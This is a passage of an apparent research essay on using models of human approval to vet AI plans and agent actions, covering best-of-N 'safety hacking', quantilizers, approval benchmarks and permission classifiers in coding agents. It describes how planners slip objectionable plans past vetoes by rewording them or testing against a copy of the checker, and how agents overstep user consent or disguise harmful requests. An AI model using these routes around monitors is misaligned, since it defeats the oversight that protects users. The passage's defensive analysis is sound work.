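In practice, variants of a plan are rarely independent. If the model rejects a plan because it involves kidnapping, rewording the section on transport won't change the result, and the chance of success may stay near 10 percent however often the planner tries. But a planner that learns from its rejections can do better than 88 percent. It learns fastest if the model returns a score, because the score shows which changes bring the plan closer to passing.

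A veto can also fail without any resubmission if the planner ranks a wrongly approved plan above the others. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 combinations for the trip to Lisbon use a false date of birth to get a youth fare, and those 60 are the cheapest. If the approval model has an independent 10 percent chance of missing each one, it lets about six through. The user asked for the lowest price, so the planner books one of those six. To prevent this, the model would have to catch all 60, which has only a 0.2 percent chance of happening.

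*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses this kind of failure in language models. The system it studies generates *N* answers, discards those that fail a learned safety filter and returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. Suppose 1 percent of all answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe answer at least 63 percent of the time when *N* is 100, and at least 99 percent when *N* is 500.

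They also proved that making the filter more accurate may only delay the problem. If a fraction *ε* of answers are unsafe but still pass the filter and outscore the rest, sampling a few times 1/*ε* answers makes an unsafe choice likely. The result depends on whether the unsafe answers that pass have the highest scores. In their setup, the scores come from a reward model, but the arithmetic is the same when a planner ranks trips by price.

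The user's goal therefore affects how safe a veto is. If the objectionable trips that the model fails to veto are expensive, a search for the lowest price will avoid them. If breaking a rule saves money, the same search will find the rule-breaking trips that the model fails to veto. A company that tests its veto on a random sample of trips would get the same result in both cases.

### Searching less, or choosing at random

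The simplest remedy is to limit the search. In the example with rare flawed plans, a planner that stopped at sixty would get nearly all the benefit and little of the harm. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, a program that finds the best stopping point for methods such as best-of-*n*. They proved that there is at most one peak, which makes the best stopping point easy to find. But the program needs a sample of true ratings for calibration, and the right limit for one kind of request may be wrong for another. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know the right limit for any particular request.

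Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, usually based on KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. The penalty also fails in theory when the reward model's errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues proved that a system can then get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model, by very occasionally giving an answer that the reward model scores far too highly.

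A planner can also choose at random among high-scoring plans. A quantilizer does this by starting with an ordinary source of plans, such as the plans people usually make, and picking at random from the top fraction *q* by score. No plan is then more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the original source. If one plan in 1,000 from that source has a hidden flaw and *q* = 0.1, the chance of choosing a flawed plan is at most 1 percent.

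In the earlier example, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth would get plans worth about 1.2 on average. A planner that took the best of 1,000 would get 2.3 if there were no flawed plans, but −1.05 if there were. Picking at random therefore gives up about half the benefit when the model's errors are mild, but prevents most of the harm when a few are severe.

This protection depends on the original source of plans being fairly safe. If a planner has already learned to write plans that the approval model scores highly, picking at random from its plans does not remove the bias. The fraction *q* must also be fairly large, because as it shrinks, the quantilizer behaves more like a planner that takes the highest score. The theorem on heavy-tailed errors shows that random choice among extremely high scorers can be worthless. Small risks also add up over many decisions, as they do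 over many approved steps.

Soft best-of-*n* is a more gradual version. It generates *n* answers and picks one at random, with each answer's probability proportional to e^(*λ* × score), so higher-scoring answers are more likely to be picked. When *λ* is 0, every answer is equally likely, and when *λ* is very large, it becomes ordinary best-of-*n*. Khalaf and colleagues tested it in a case where the reward model scored only the top 5 percent of answers incorrectly. With a well-chosen *λ*, it beat ordinary best-of-*n* by about 10 percent once *n* reached roughly 50.

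### Penalizing uncertainty

Another approach is to distrust high scores where the model has little evidence. The Bayesian correction did this by ranking the familiar plan, which scored 2, above the strange one, which scored 3. Huang and colleagues designed a method for language models that applies similar caution to rare answers. It favors answers with higher scores but limits how much it can raise the probability of any answer. If the limit is tenfold, an answer that the language model would give once in 10,000 times can come up at most about once in 1,000, however many answers the system examines.

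Proofs show that this method's guaranteed performance does not fall as the search grows, and that no method can do much better with the same reward model. The method mainly protects against a bad reward model and adds little when the reward model is good. On the school mathematics problems, it turned the 5.6 percent loss with the weakest reward model into a gain of 0.9 percent, which was too small to distinguish from zero. With the strongest reward model, it gained 12.4 percent, slightly less than best-of-*N*.

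*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a similar result on the same problems. Accuracy with ordinary best-of-*N* rose and then fell as *N* grew, while a version that penalized unfamiliar answers kept improving.

Like MONA, caution can rule out a very good plan for being unfamiliar. It also works only if the system can recognize what is unfamiliar. A youth fare with a false date of birth looks almost the same as an ordinary one, so a penalty for unfamiliarity would barely lower its score.

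Limiting how far a system can favor particular answers also can't fix a faulty veto. Wachi and colleagues distinguish the share of unsafe answers that get past a filter from the extra weight that ranking then gives them. Such limits reduce the extra weight but don't change the share that gets past. In the earlier example, even a system that chose at random from the plans that passed would pick an objectionable one about 0.1 percent of the time.

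### Several predictors and fewer attempts

Averaging the scores of several approval models reduces the errors they don't share. In the search through 1,000 plans with normal errors, one model finds a plan worth 2.3 on average. Four models with independent errors, each as accurate as the first, would find one worth 2.9. But if the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.8, they would find one worth only 2.4. Like critics that run on the same model, predictors trained on the same data are likely to share many errors, so adding more may help little. A planner could also use the lowest of the four scores instead of the average, which protects better against a plan that only one model overrates but doesn't help if all four overrate it.

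A second model is more useful if the company hides it from the planner. Suppose the planner revises an objectionable plan up to 20 times until the first model passes it, and the second model then checks the result once. If each model misses 10 percent of objectionable plans, independently of the other, the chance that such a plan gets through falls from 88 percent with the first model alone to about 9 percent with both. This works only while the planner cannot adapt to the second model. If a rejection sends the plan back for another 20 revisions, the planner will soon be searching for plans that both models pass.

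To address this, a service might allow three attempts and then refer the plan to a person, with the rejected versions attached. That keeps the chance of a mistaken pass at 27 percent instead of 88 percent, and the reviewer can see that the planner has been rewording a bad idea. The service can also withhold the score, reporting only whether a plan passed, and count near-copies of a rejected plan as further attempts at the same one.

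These limits do nothing if the planner has its own copy of the approval model or has learned to imitate it. It can then test thousands of variants privately and submit only the one that passes. This is a particular danger when the same language model both plans and predicts approval, because the planner may be able to predict the verdict without making a request that the company could count.

### When strong optimization makes a system safer

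Drexler argued in 2019 that stronger optimization can make AI systems safer, which seems to contradict these results. He compares AI systems to vehicles. Optimizing a vehicle for one job removes what it would need for others, so a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, optimizing a translation system removes activity that doesn't help it translate.

Drexler limits this claim to tasks that are bounded in space, time and scope, and whose measure of success counts resource use and unwanted effects on people against the system. Under these conditions, distant effects do not raise the system's score. Elaborate schemes also become less attractive, because the computing power needed to work them out lowers the score.

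The argument is strongest for penalties on things that engineers can measure directly, such as computing time, money spent and the number of outside systems contacted. A penalty for each plan examined would make a travel planner stop searching sooner, which also protects against the optimizer's curse. Optimizing the whole service more strongly would then weaken its search for plans that the approval model scores highly.

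The argument is weaker for unwanted effects on people. Drexler would use models of human approval to help identify them, so this part of what the system minimizes would be a prediction. Suppose a delivery robot's planner looks for the shortest route with no predicted harm to anyone, and the model doesn't predict that parking on a certain ramp will block wheelchairs. A route that involves parking there would count as harmless, and if it is the shortest, a better planner is more likely to find it.

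A false date of birth takes no extra computing power and reduces the price, so optimizing a service for low computing use and low prices favours using one, even when both are measured accurately. Designers could avoid relying on the approval model here by having the booking system take the date of birth from the traveller's passport record and giving the planner no way to change it. The planner could then search all 6,000 combinations without finding a trip that depended on a false date.

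## How accurately models predict human approval

A planner that searches through many plans tends to choose ones that the approval model overrates, so designers need to know how large the model's errors are and where they occur. Both depend on the kind of approval the model is supposed to predict.

### Which approval, and whose

Suppose a traveller rates a hotel 0.9 after seeing photographs of its river view, then 0.4 after carrying a suitcase up five flights of stairs because there is no lift. A model that predicts 0.9 correctly predicts the traveller's first reaction but not their informed approval, which is usually what the traveller wants the service to act on.

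People's first reactions to a plan are much easier to collect than their informed approval. To measure informed approval, researchers have to explain the plan and its consequences before asking people what they think, and people may still misunderstand or overlook something. Asking people after the plan has been carried out gives better information about its consequences, but luck also affects their ratings. For example, a traveller whose flight was cancelled may give a sensible booking a low rating.

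The model also needs to predict the right person's approval. If 97 out of 100 guests rate the hotel 0.9 and three guests who use wheelchairs rate it 0, the average is 0.87. A model can predict that average exactly and still recommend a hotel that one of those three guests cannot enter.

People can also approve of an outcome but disapprove of the action that led to it. Many travellers would be happy with a cheap, uneventful trip but would object if they learned that the service had entered a false date of birth to get the fare. A test in which people rate only the finished trip would not show whether the model can predict that objection.

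### Choosing the best of four answers

Developers have tested reward models more systematically than most other approval models. Tests before *RewardBench 2* (2025) commonly gave a reward model two answers to a request and checked whether it scored the better one higher. *RewardBench 2* uses one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. Its requests come from people, cover six domains, and did not appear in earlier tests.

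The benchmark also circulated under the name *RewardEval*. On average, models score about 20 points lower on it than on the widely used original RewardBench. The new requests are meant to be harder, but choosing among four answers instead of two would lower scores even if the requests were equally hard. Suppose a reward model picks the better of two answers 90 percent of the time, and its errors are normally distributed and independent. Given one good answer and three equally bad ones, it would pick the good one only about 78 percent of the time.

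Scores on the new benchmark correlate strongly with how well reward models perform in use, including in best-of-*N* sampling, so the benchmark is helpful for choosing between reward models. It is less helpful for deciding how far to trust one as a judge of plans, because each request in the benchmark has an answer marked as correct. A planner may have to choose between a cheaper trip and a more comfortable one, and the right choice depends on the traveller.

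### What a high correlation can hide

Other researchers have compared models with people more directly. The Delphi project trained a model to make moral judgements, and Park and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate how people would answer surveys. These results are easy to misread because a model can do very well by one measure and badly by another.

Suppose a model's ratings of a varied set of moral scenarios have a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings. Much of that correlation could come from easy contrasts, such as rating murder below helping a stranger. A planner mostly compares similar plans. If the standard deviation of people's ratings is only a fifth as large for those plans as for the scenarios, and the model's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.52.

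Predicting people's average rating is easier than predicting one person's rating. Suppose half the variation in individual ratings comes from differences between scenarios and half from differences between people. A model that predicted every average perfectly would then have a correlation of only 0.71 with individual ratings. The average may be the more useful prediction for a law that applies to everyone, but it is a poor substitute for the customer's own view in a travel service with one customer.

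People do not always answer the same question the same way. If people repeat 75 percent of their answers when they retake a survey, and a model matches 60 percent of their first answers, researchers could report that the model is 80 percent as accurate as the people themselves. The comparison is fair, because nobody should expect a model to predict answers that people give almost at random. But the model is still wrong about 40 percent of the answers, and a service that relies on its predictions would act on those mistakes.

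### Experts judging research proposals

Predicting expert judgement is a harder test. Anthropic wants to know whether AI systems can help choose which safety research to pursue. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers would prefer.

The researchers began with 93 proposals written by people. They used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have led to each one, added some of their own, and kept 45 questions in total. The model then wrote 135 new proposals to answer them. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence. Four of them judged the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

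Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. Agreement by chance would be 50 percent.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
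| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the experts agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, but it made an expert's strong confidence a better sign that other experts would agree. Experts were strongly confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons they made after discussion.

An approval model trained on all the first judgements would therefore have had very little to learn from. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. Limiting each proposal to ten pairs left 92 pairs in total, and other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen preference an estimated 77 percent of the time.

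Accuracy ranged from about 41 to 60 percent among the 19 models tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest and was the only model far enough above 50 percent to rule out chance by the researchers' standard.

Even that result is weaker than it looks, because Fable 5 was the best of many models. If 19 models each had fixed preferences unrelated to the experts', the highest score on 92 independent pairs would average about 60 percent. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to models instead of plans. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's result was not only luck. Its accuracy rose from 48 percent to 60 percent when it used more computing power to reason. More computing power also raised its accuracy from 46 percent to 58 percent when it scored proposals one at a time, as an approval model would. But both tests used the same benchmark, so they do not independently confirm the result.

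Some other frontier models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored too close to 50 percent to rule out chance. General ability therefore does not seem to be enough to predict what these experts prefer.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. He says it seems very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, which may not match what the user intended. These are a commentator's impressions from ordinary work, but they suggest that a system can get better at predicting a grader without getting better at predicting a person.

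### How far the models are from the experts

The difference between 60 percent and 77 percent understates how much better the experts did, because the 77 percent comes from comparing two sets of judgements that both contain mistakes.

Suppose that each pair has one proposal that experts would prefer if they had enough time, and that every expert independently identifies it with probability *a*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

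*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

If two equally accurate experts agree on 77 percent of comparisons and make errors independently, each identifies the considered preference about 87 percent of the time. A model that always predicted the considered preference would then match only about 87 percent of the benchmark's labels, because the rest of the labels would be wrong. By the same reasoning, a model that matches 60 percent of the labels identifies the considered preference about 64 percent of the time.

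This calculation assumes that a considered preference exists for every pair. If experts would still disagree about a pair after unlimited discussion, no model could do well by predicting a single answer, and predicting how many experts would take each side would be more useful.

A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the experts nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The experts had 90 minutes to score five groups of three proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models wrote fairly little before answering and could not search the web. Both might do better with more time, so the benchmark measures how well models predict quick expert judgements more than how well they predict informed approval.

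It also has only 92 pairs, so chance alone can easily move a score by ten points, and the pairs are not fully independent because they use only 50 proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a major conference and labelled with the soundness scores that peer reviewers gave those papers. With that many cases, the margin of error on a simple accuracy score would be about three points.

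But reviewers in the larger benchmark judged papers that reported results, while a model sees only the proposal. A reviewer may give a low score because the experiment had a flaw that nobody could have spotted in the plan. The scores also measure soundness, and a sound proposal may still waste a researcher's time.

### Why experts disagreed

Recordings of the discussions in the safety benchmark help to explain why approval was so hard to predict. Baig and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause:

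| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would happen, such as how well a technique would generalize | 23% |
| Different views of importance, tractability and novelty, or of how to weigh them | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
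| Unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge. A model of informed approval should predict what the researcher would think after someone had pointed out these mistakes. A model of first reactions would have to predict the mistakes themselves, including which researcher would misread which sentence.

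The largest single cause was a difference in forecasts. Two researchers can want the same things from a safety project and disagree about whether it will work. They disagree about *F*, the forecast, in the formula *A*(*F*(*s*, *a*)), and better knowledge of human values would not settle that. If a system asks people to rate a described plan, their ratings will reflect both their values and their own forecasts, and an approval model trained on those ratings will learn the two together. Showing everyone the same forecast outcome would make it easier to learn what they value, though the forecast might be wrong.

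Only about a fifth of the disagreements were clearly about what matters. All ten people in this test worked in the same small field, so that share might be much larger in disagreements about a pension system or a plan to close a street.

### How the models went wrong

Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of a preference by up to 25 percentage points. Given a £380 trip and a £590 trip, a travel planner with the same fault might predict that a user would prefer whichever was listed first. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes this direct effect. Even after averaging, models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate.

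Such instability is a particular problem if the system uses the model to decide when to ask a person, because that decision requires a reliable estimate of how likely the system's best guess is to be wrong. A model cannot provide that estimate if its probability moves by 25 points when nothing relevant has changed.

The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions given to both the researchers and the models discouraged this. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that the question had driven 42 percent of their predictions, compared with 5 percent when the questions differed. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but this comparison included only 18 pairs, so the gain amounts to about three pairs.

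When a service acts for a user, the opposite error would often be worse. The user's request should usually count for a great deal. But a planner that judges its plans by how closely they match the wording of the request could miss things the user forgot to mention, such as the need for a bed every night. An approval model is supposed to supply these missing requirements.

Giving the models examples of researchers' past preferences helped some models but not others. In their explanations, models with examples often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a researcher seemed to like. A travel service could make the same kind of mistake if it learned that a user chose three hotels with river views but missed that all three were also the closest to a meeting. More examples from the same user would help only if they showed whether the view or the distance mattered.

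### Whether concern is easier to predict

Drexler expects a model to predict whether people will care about something more reliably than whether they will approve. Part of this follows from arithmetic. Let *x* be a person's approval on a scale from −1 to 1, let *y* be the model's prediction, and treat the distance from 0 as concern. For any two numbers,

| |*y*| − |*x*| | ≤ |*y* − *x*|.

The error in predicted concern is therefore never larger than the error in predicted approval. For example, a model that predicts strong approval of a plan the person strongly dislikes still correctly predicts that the person cares about it.

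An approval-predicting model may fail to detect concern. Suppose a resident is equally likely to rate a street closure 1, for strong approval, or −1, for strong disapproval. A model trained to minimize its average squared error will predict 0, which looks the same as indifference and is equally far from both ratings. If the model instead gave the probability of each rating, it would report a 50 percent chance of each, and the service could determine that it should ask the resident.

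Drexler's proposal needs a model of how opinions are distributed within a group. A model that predicts only the group's average does not provide this, however accurate it is, and most tests of average agreement do not measure how well a model predicts the distribution.

To know when to seek another opinion, a person needs some sense of whether others would agree. Before discussion, the researchers' confidence ratings were a poor guide to this. Agreement was 59 percent when they were strongly confident and 56 percent when they were weakly confident. Their confidence was a much better guide after discussion. If models learn how certain to be from people's first reactions, they may learn to be confident when they shouldn't be.

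A fair test of Drexler's claim would have a model predict both concern and approval for the same cases, and compare its accuracy on each with that of a simple guess. If people care about 95 percent of the plans in a test, a model that always predicts concern would be right 95 percent of the time without having learned anything, and it would never help a service decide which questions to leave out. The test would need many cases that look alarming but don't bother people, and many that look trivial but do bother them.

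### Unfamiliar plans, minorities and rare disasters

Good benchmark results apply to plans like those in the benchmark. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that many safety failures come from systems behaving wrongly in situations unlike their training, and that such situations are unavoidable in general settings. On this view, developers cannot solve the problem by learning in advance a reward function that is correct everywhere, and systems also need to detect when they are uncertain or in unfamiliar situations.

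Researchers have studied the detection of unfamiliar inputs widely for image classifiers but less for agents. An image classifier can flag a photograph that looks unlike its training images. An agent's travel plan, however, may combine familiar steps, such as storing a card, accepting new terms and making a small payment, in an unfamiliar way. An approval model whose training data included every step but not the combination might still give the whole plan a confident score.

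A model can have high overall accuracy and still make serious errors about minorities. Suppose 10 percent of users disagree with everyone else on one question in five. A model that always predicts the majority's answer is right 98 percent of the time overall and 80 percent of the time for the minority, but it is wrong about the minority on every question where they disagree. Developers can find these errors by reporting accuracy separately for each group, but they have to know which groups to look for, and people who share an unusual view may have little else in common.

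Models are also hard to test on rare actions with serious effects. If one plan in 10,000 contains such an action, a random test of 1,099 plans has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. Developers would learn more by writing dangerous plans to test the model, or by running Drexler's contest to fool the AI. They would still need random tests, because a high score on those cases would not show how accurate the model was in everyday use.

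The safety benchmark also excludes close cases, keeping only pairs with a clear preference. This was sensible because experts often disagree about close pairs. For proposals that answered different questions, requiring a gap of at least two points raised agreement from 64 percent to 79 percent. But after a planner has discarded its worst options, most of the remaining choices will be close, so the model's accuracy on clear pairs will overstate its accuracy on the choices it actually makes.

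### When human judgement is wrong

A model could predict human approval perfectly and still give bad advice, because people can approve of things they would reject if they understood them. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike their training, or when someone designs an input to fool them. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar weaknesses, and warns that even AI systems that are trying to help could expose these weaknesses by accident.

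People have long experience of judging whether a friend's advice is sincere, but much less of judging a system that has read everything they ever wrote and can produce a hundred versions of an argument. An extremely persuasive but wrong argument would mislead a person in roughly the way a doctored image misleads an image classifier. If most people would accept the argument, an accurate approval model will predict that they approve, and this correct prediction will raise its accuracy score.

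More ratings of the same kind would only help the model reproduce the mistake more accurately. Better data would have to come from people with more time, more information or help finding the argument's flaws. Discussions in the safety benchmark provided such help on a small scale when one researcher pointed out that another had misread a proposal. They worked because somebody had noticed the mistake, but in a new situation everyone might make the same one.

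Dai raised the issue in the comments on Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report. He complained that Drexler had privately called the two problems "critically important" but had given such matters only three short paragraphs in the report. Dai also thought the report put too much weight on what people might choose to do with AI. He preferred to ask how to design the whole system, including the people, to minimize the total risk.

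Shah replied that the services model made him more optimistic about these problems. People could build further services to assess how disruptive a new technology would be, how far human values leave a question open, whether a plan closes off later choices, and what blind spots people have. An approval model might predict that users would happily let a travel service make all their decisions, while another service warned that they would find this hard to reverse. The second service would only need to detect that the users' present approval was a poor basis for a permanent choice, not determine what they ought to want.

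Dai asked how anyone would build such services. There is little training data about the effects of technologies that don't exist yet, and past cases may not generalize to new social conditions. A narrow system could easily miss anything new. A general-purpose reasoner might do better, but by the time one existed, AI would already have created many technologies that are risky for people to encounter.

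Shah admitted that he could not explain how to build them. He was optimistic because AI was generally taking on more complex tasks, and because he hoped people could break hard questions into smaller ones that existing services could answer. That seems realistic for some of his examples. A service can check whether a user could cancel a subscription, and doing so doesn't require solving any deep problem about human values. Finding a blind spot that everyone shares is much harder, because the smaller questions and their answers may all reflect it.

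Dai then worried that the most important safety services might depend on many others and so come late, or might never come, while simpler services that are dangerous without them would already be widely available and hard to restrict. Shah said this seemed right and that he did not think anyone was arguing against it.

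## Tests and products in which one model vets another system's actions

Developers have already connected models of human judgement to systems that perform other tasks. In early examples, those systems played text adventure games. In more recent ones, the model decides whether a coding agent may run a command on someone's computer, a decision the user previously had to make.

### A conscience for a game-playing agent

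*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a classifier trained on everyday moral judgements could restrain an agent playing 25 text adventure games, most of them from the 1980s. Players type commands such as "open door" and earn points by solving puzzles. By the researchers' standards, 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points in expert solutions were immoral.

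To measure harm, the researchers spent six months marking harmful actions in the games' source code and rating their severity from 1 to 3. They rated theft 2 and murder 3. An agent's harm score is the total severity of the harm it does to others in one attempt at a game.

The agent learned by trial and error to estimate the value *v*(*c*, *a*) of each command *a* in context *c*, meaning how much it would help the agent's game score. The classifier received the command as a short sentence, such as "I steal the lamp", and returned a score *h*(*a*) for how immoral it was. If that score exceeded a threshold, the system replaced the command's value with

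*v*(*c*, *a*) − 10.

A penalty of 10 was large enough to work as a veto. The researchers also tried subtracting ten times the classifier's raw score, and a veto that used their own harm ratings instead of the classifier:

| Agent | Harm score | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral check | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier as a veto | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Classifier's raw score as a penalty | 2.42 | 3.08% |
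| Veto using the researchers' ratings | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The classifier reduced harm by 39 percent and barely reduced the agent's progress. (The paper's text gives a reduction of 64 percent, which does not match its averages.) Two of the games account for about half of the improvement, and in three games the agent did more harm with the classifier than without it.

The veto removed nearly all the harm when it used the researchers' own ratings. The classifier was the weak part and was right only 63.4 percent of the time on a hard test of moral judgement. Using its raw score as a penalty made both results worse than using a threshold, because small errors in the score then affected the choice between harmless commands.

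The classifier also judged commands without their context, so it could label "I steal the lamp" as wrong but could not determine whether "I open the valve" would flood a room with someone inside. In Drexler's terms, the system had an approval model but did not supply it with a forecast of each action's results.

The veto reduced these agents' progress only slightly, but it might take many more points from an agent good enough to finish the games. These agents completed less than 4 percent of a game on average. The expert solutions completed every game, and their harm score averaged 14.12 even though they included few unnecessary harmful actions.

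In 2023, Pan and colleagues extended this kind of test to choose-your-own-adventure stories with a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, which also measures deception and attempts to gain power.

### Permission checks in coding agents

Coding agents write software and run commands for a user, and a wrong command can delete a company's data. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code therefore asked the user's permission before each risky step, but people get tired of answering. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. Some of this difference is reasonable, since most individual commands are probably safe. But people may also examine a plan more carefully than the hundredth command that carries it out, which would be a problem for systems that rely on people to approve every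 step.

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier answers most of these requests instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. The agent can read files and edit the user's project without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which was a separate call to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the mode launched.

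The classifier checks each action against more than twenty rules that forbid things like destroying data, sending private information elsewhere and weakening security. It then considers whether the user authorized the action. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the agent is not allowed to delete branches from a shared server, because the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer.

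The classifier's veto is based partly on predicted approval. The user still sets the task, and a clear instruction to delete the shared branches can change the classifier's decision. Anthropic later added a few rules that user instructions cannot override, including one against sending code or passwords to outsiders. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

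### What the classifier sees and misses

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. This addresses the problem of a planner that describes kidnapping as "recruiting subjects", because the classifier judges the command without seeing the description.

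Leaving out the results protects the classifier from malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, but it also removes useful facts. If the agent cancels job 123, the classifier may not be able to tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. Anthropic found that including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what users wanted. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier let through the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

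To save time, the classifier first makes a quick decision that favors blocking. It reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, 52 real actions that had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data:

| Stage | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real excessive actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
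|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick decision, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The extra reasoning prevents most mistaken blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent figure is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. Forecasting a command's effects more accurately would not correct this mistake, because the classifier had already identified them.

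When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the user. This limits how many versions of a bad plan an agent can try to get past the classifier. If no user is available, the session ends.

Anthropic also faced a version of Ngo's coordinator problem. A coding agent can delegate work to a second agent, whose "user" is then the first agent. A classifier given only the second agent's instructions would treat all of them as authorized, even if the real user had asked for something else. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the user's original request is still visible.

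### How the classifiers compare with people

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task with an agent that asked for permission. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier in auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. The classifier did equally well throughout.

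The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose data was at risk. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

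OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request. The reviewer considers the risk and the user's intentions, and can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

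Trębacz and colleagues use figures from OpenAI's own use to illustrate how much human attention this can save. Out of 10,000 actions, 720 required review and would previously have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected seven. After the seven rejections, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

The drawback of fewer interruptions is that nobody looks at the actions the reviewer wrongly approves. In a test on artificial cases of an agent overstepping, the reviewer missed 9.7 percent. The reviewer also does not check what the agent does inside the sandbox, and a deceptive agent could make a harmful request look innocent. Trębacz and colleagues therefore say that the reviewer is not a guarantee of security or a defence against an agent that deliberately hides its aims.

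### Predicting harm instead of approval

A guardrail could also predict whether an action will cause harm, rather than whether people would approve of it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that could do this. It would develop theories to explain its observations and use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold.

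Such a guardrail might catch the drug trial that an approval model would pass because nobody had foreseen the danger to the heart. Scientist AI is meant to distinguish "someone wrote that this drug is safe" from "this drug is safe", and to estimate the probability of the second statement from all the evidence. If similar drugs had damaged the heart, it might estimate a substantial risk even though every expert had approved the trial.

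A harm predictor can also miss actions that an approval model would catch, such as entering a false date of birth to get a youth fare, which might cause very little harm. Conversely, permanently deleting a folder destroys data, but the user may want that. Anthropic's classifier considers both the danger of an action and the user's consent because neither alone is enough to decide these cases.

People also have to say what counts as harm, and their instructions can be ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues would have the guardrail consider several interpretations of a safety rule. Suppose a rule requires a travel service to protect its users' privacy, and the service wants to send a passport number to a hotel. The guardrail might assign an 80 percent chance that the rule allows this and a 20 percent chance that it doesn't. If the threshold for blocking is a 10 percent chance of a violation, the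 guardrail would block the action even though the most likely interpretation allows it. The service could then ask the user. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) develops a related idea, in which a guardrail with an uncertain estimate of harm can allow an action, refuse it or refer the decision elsewhere.

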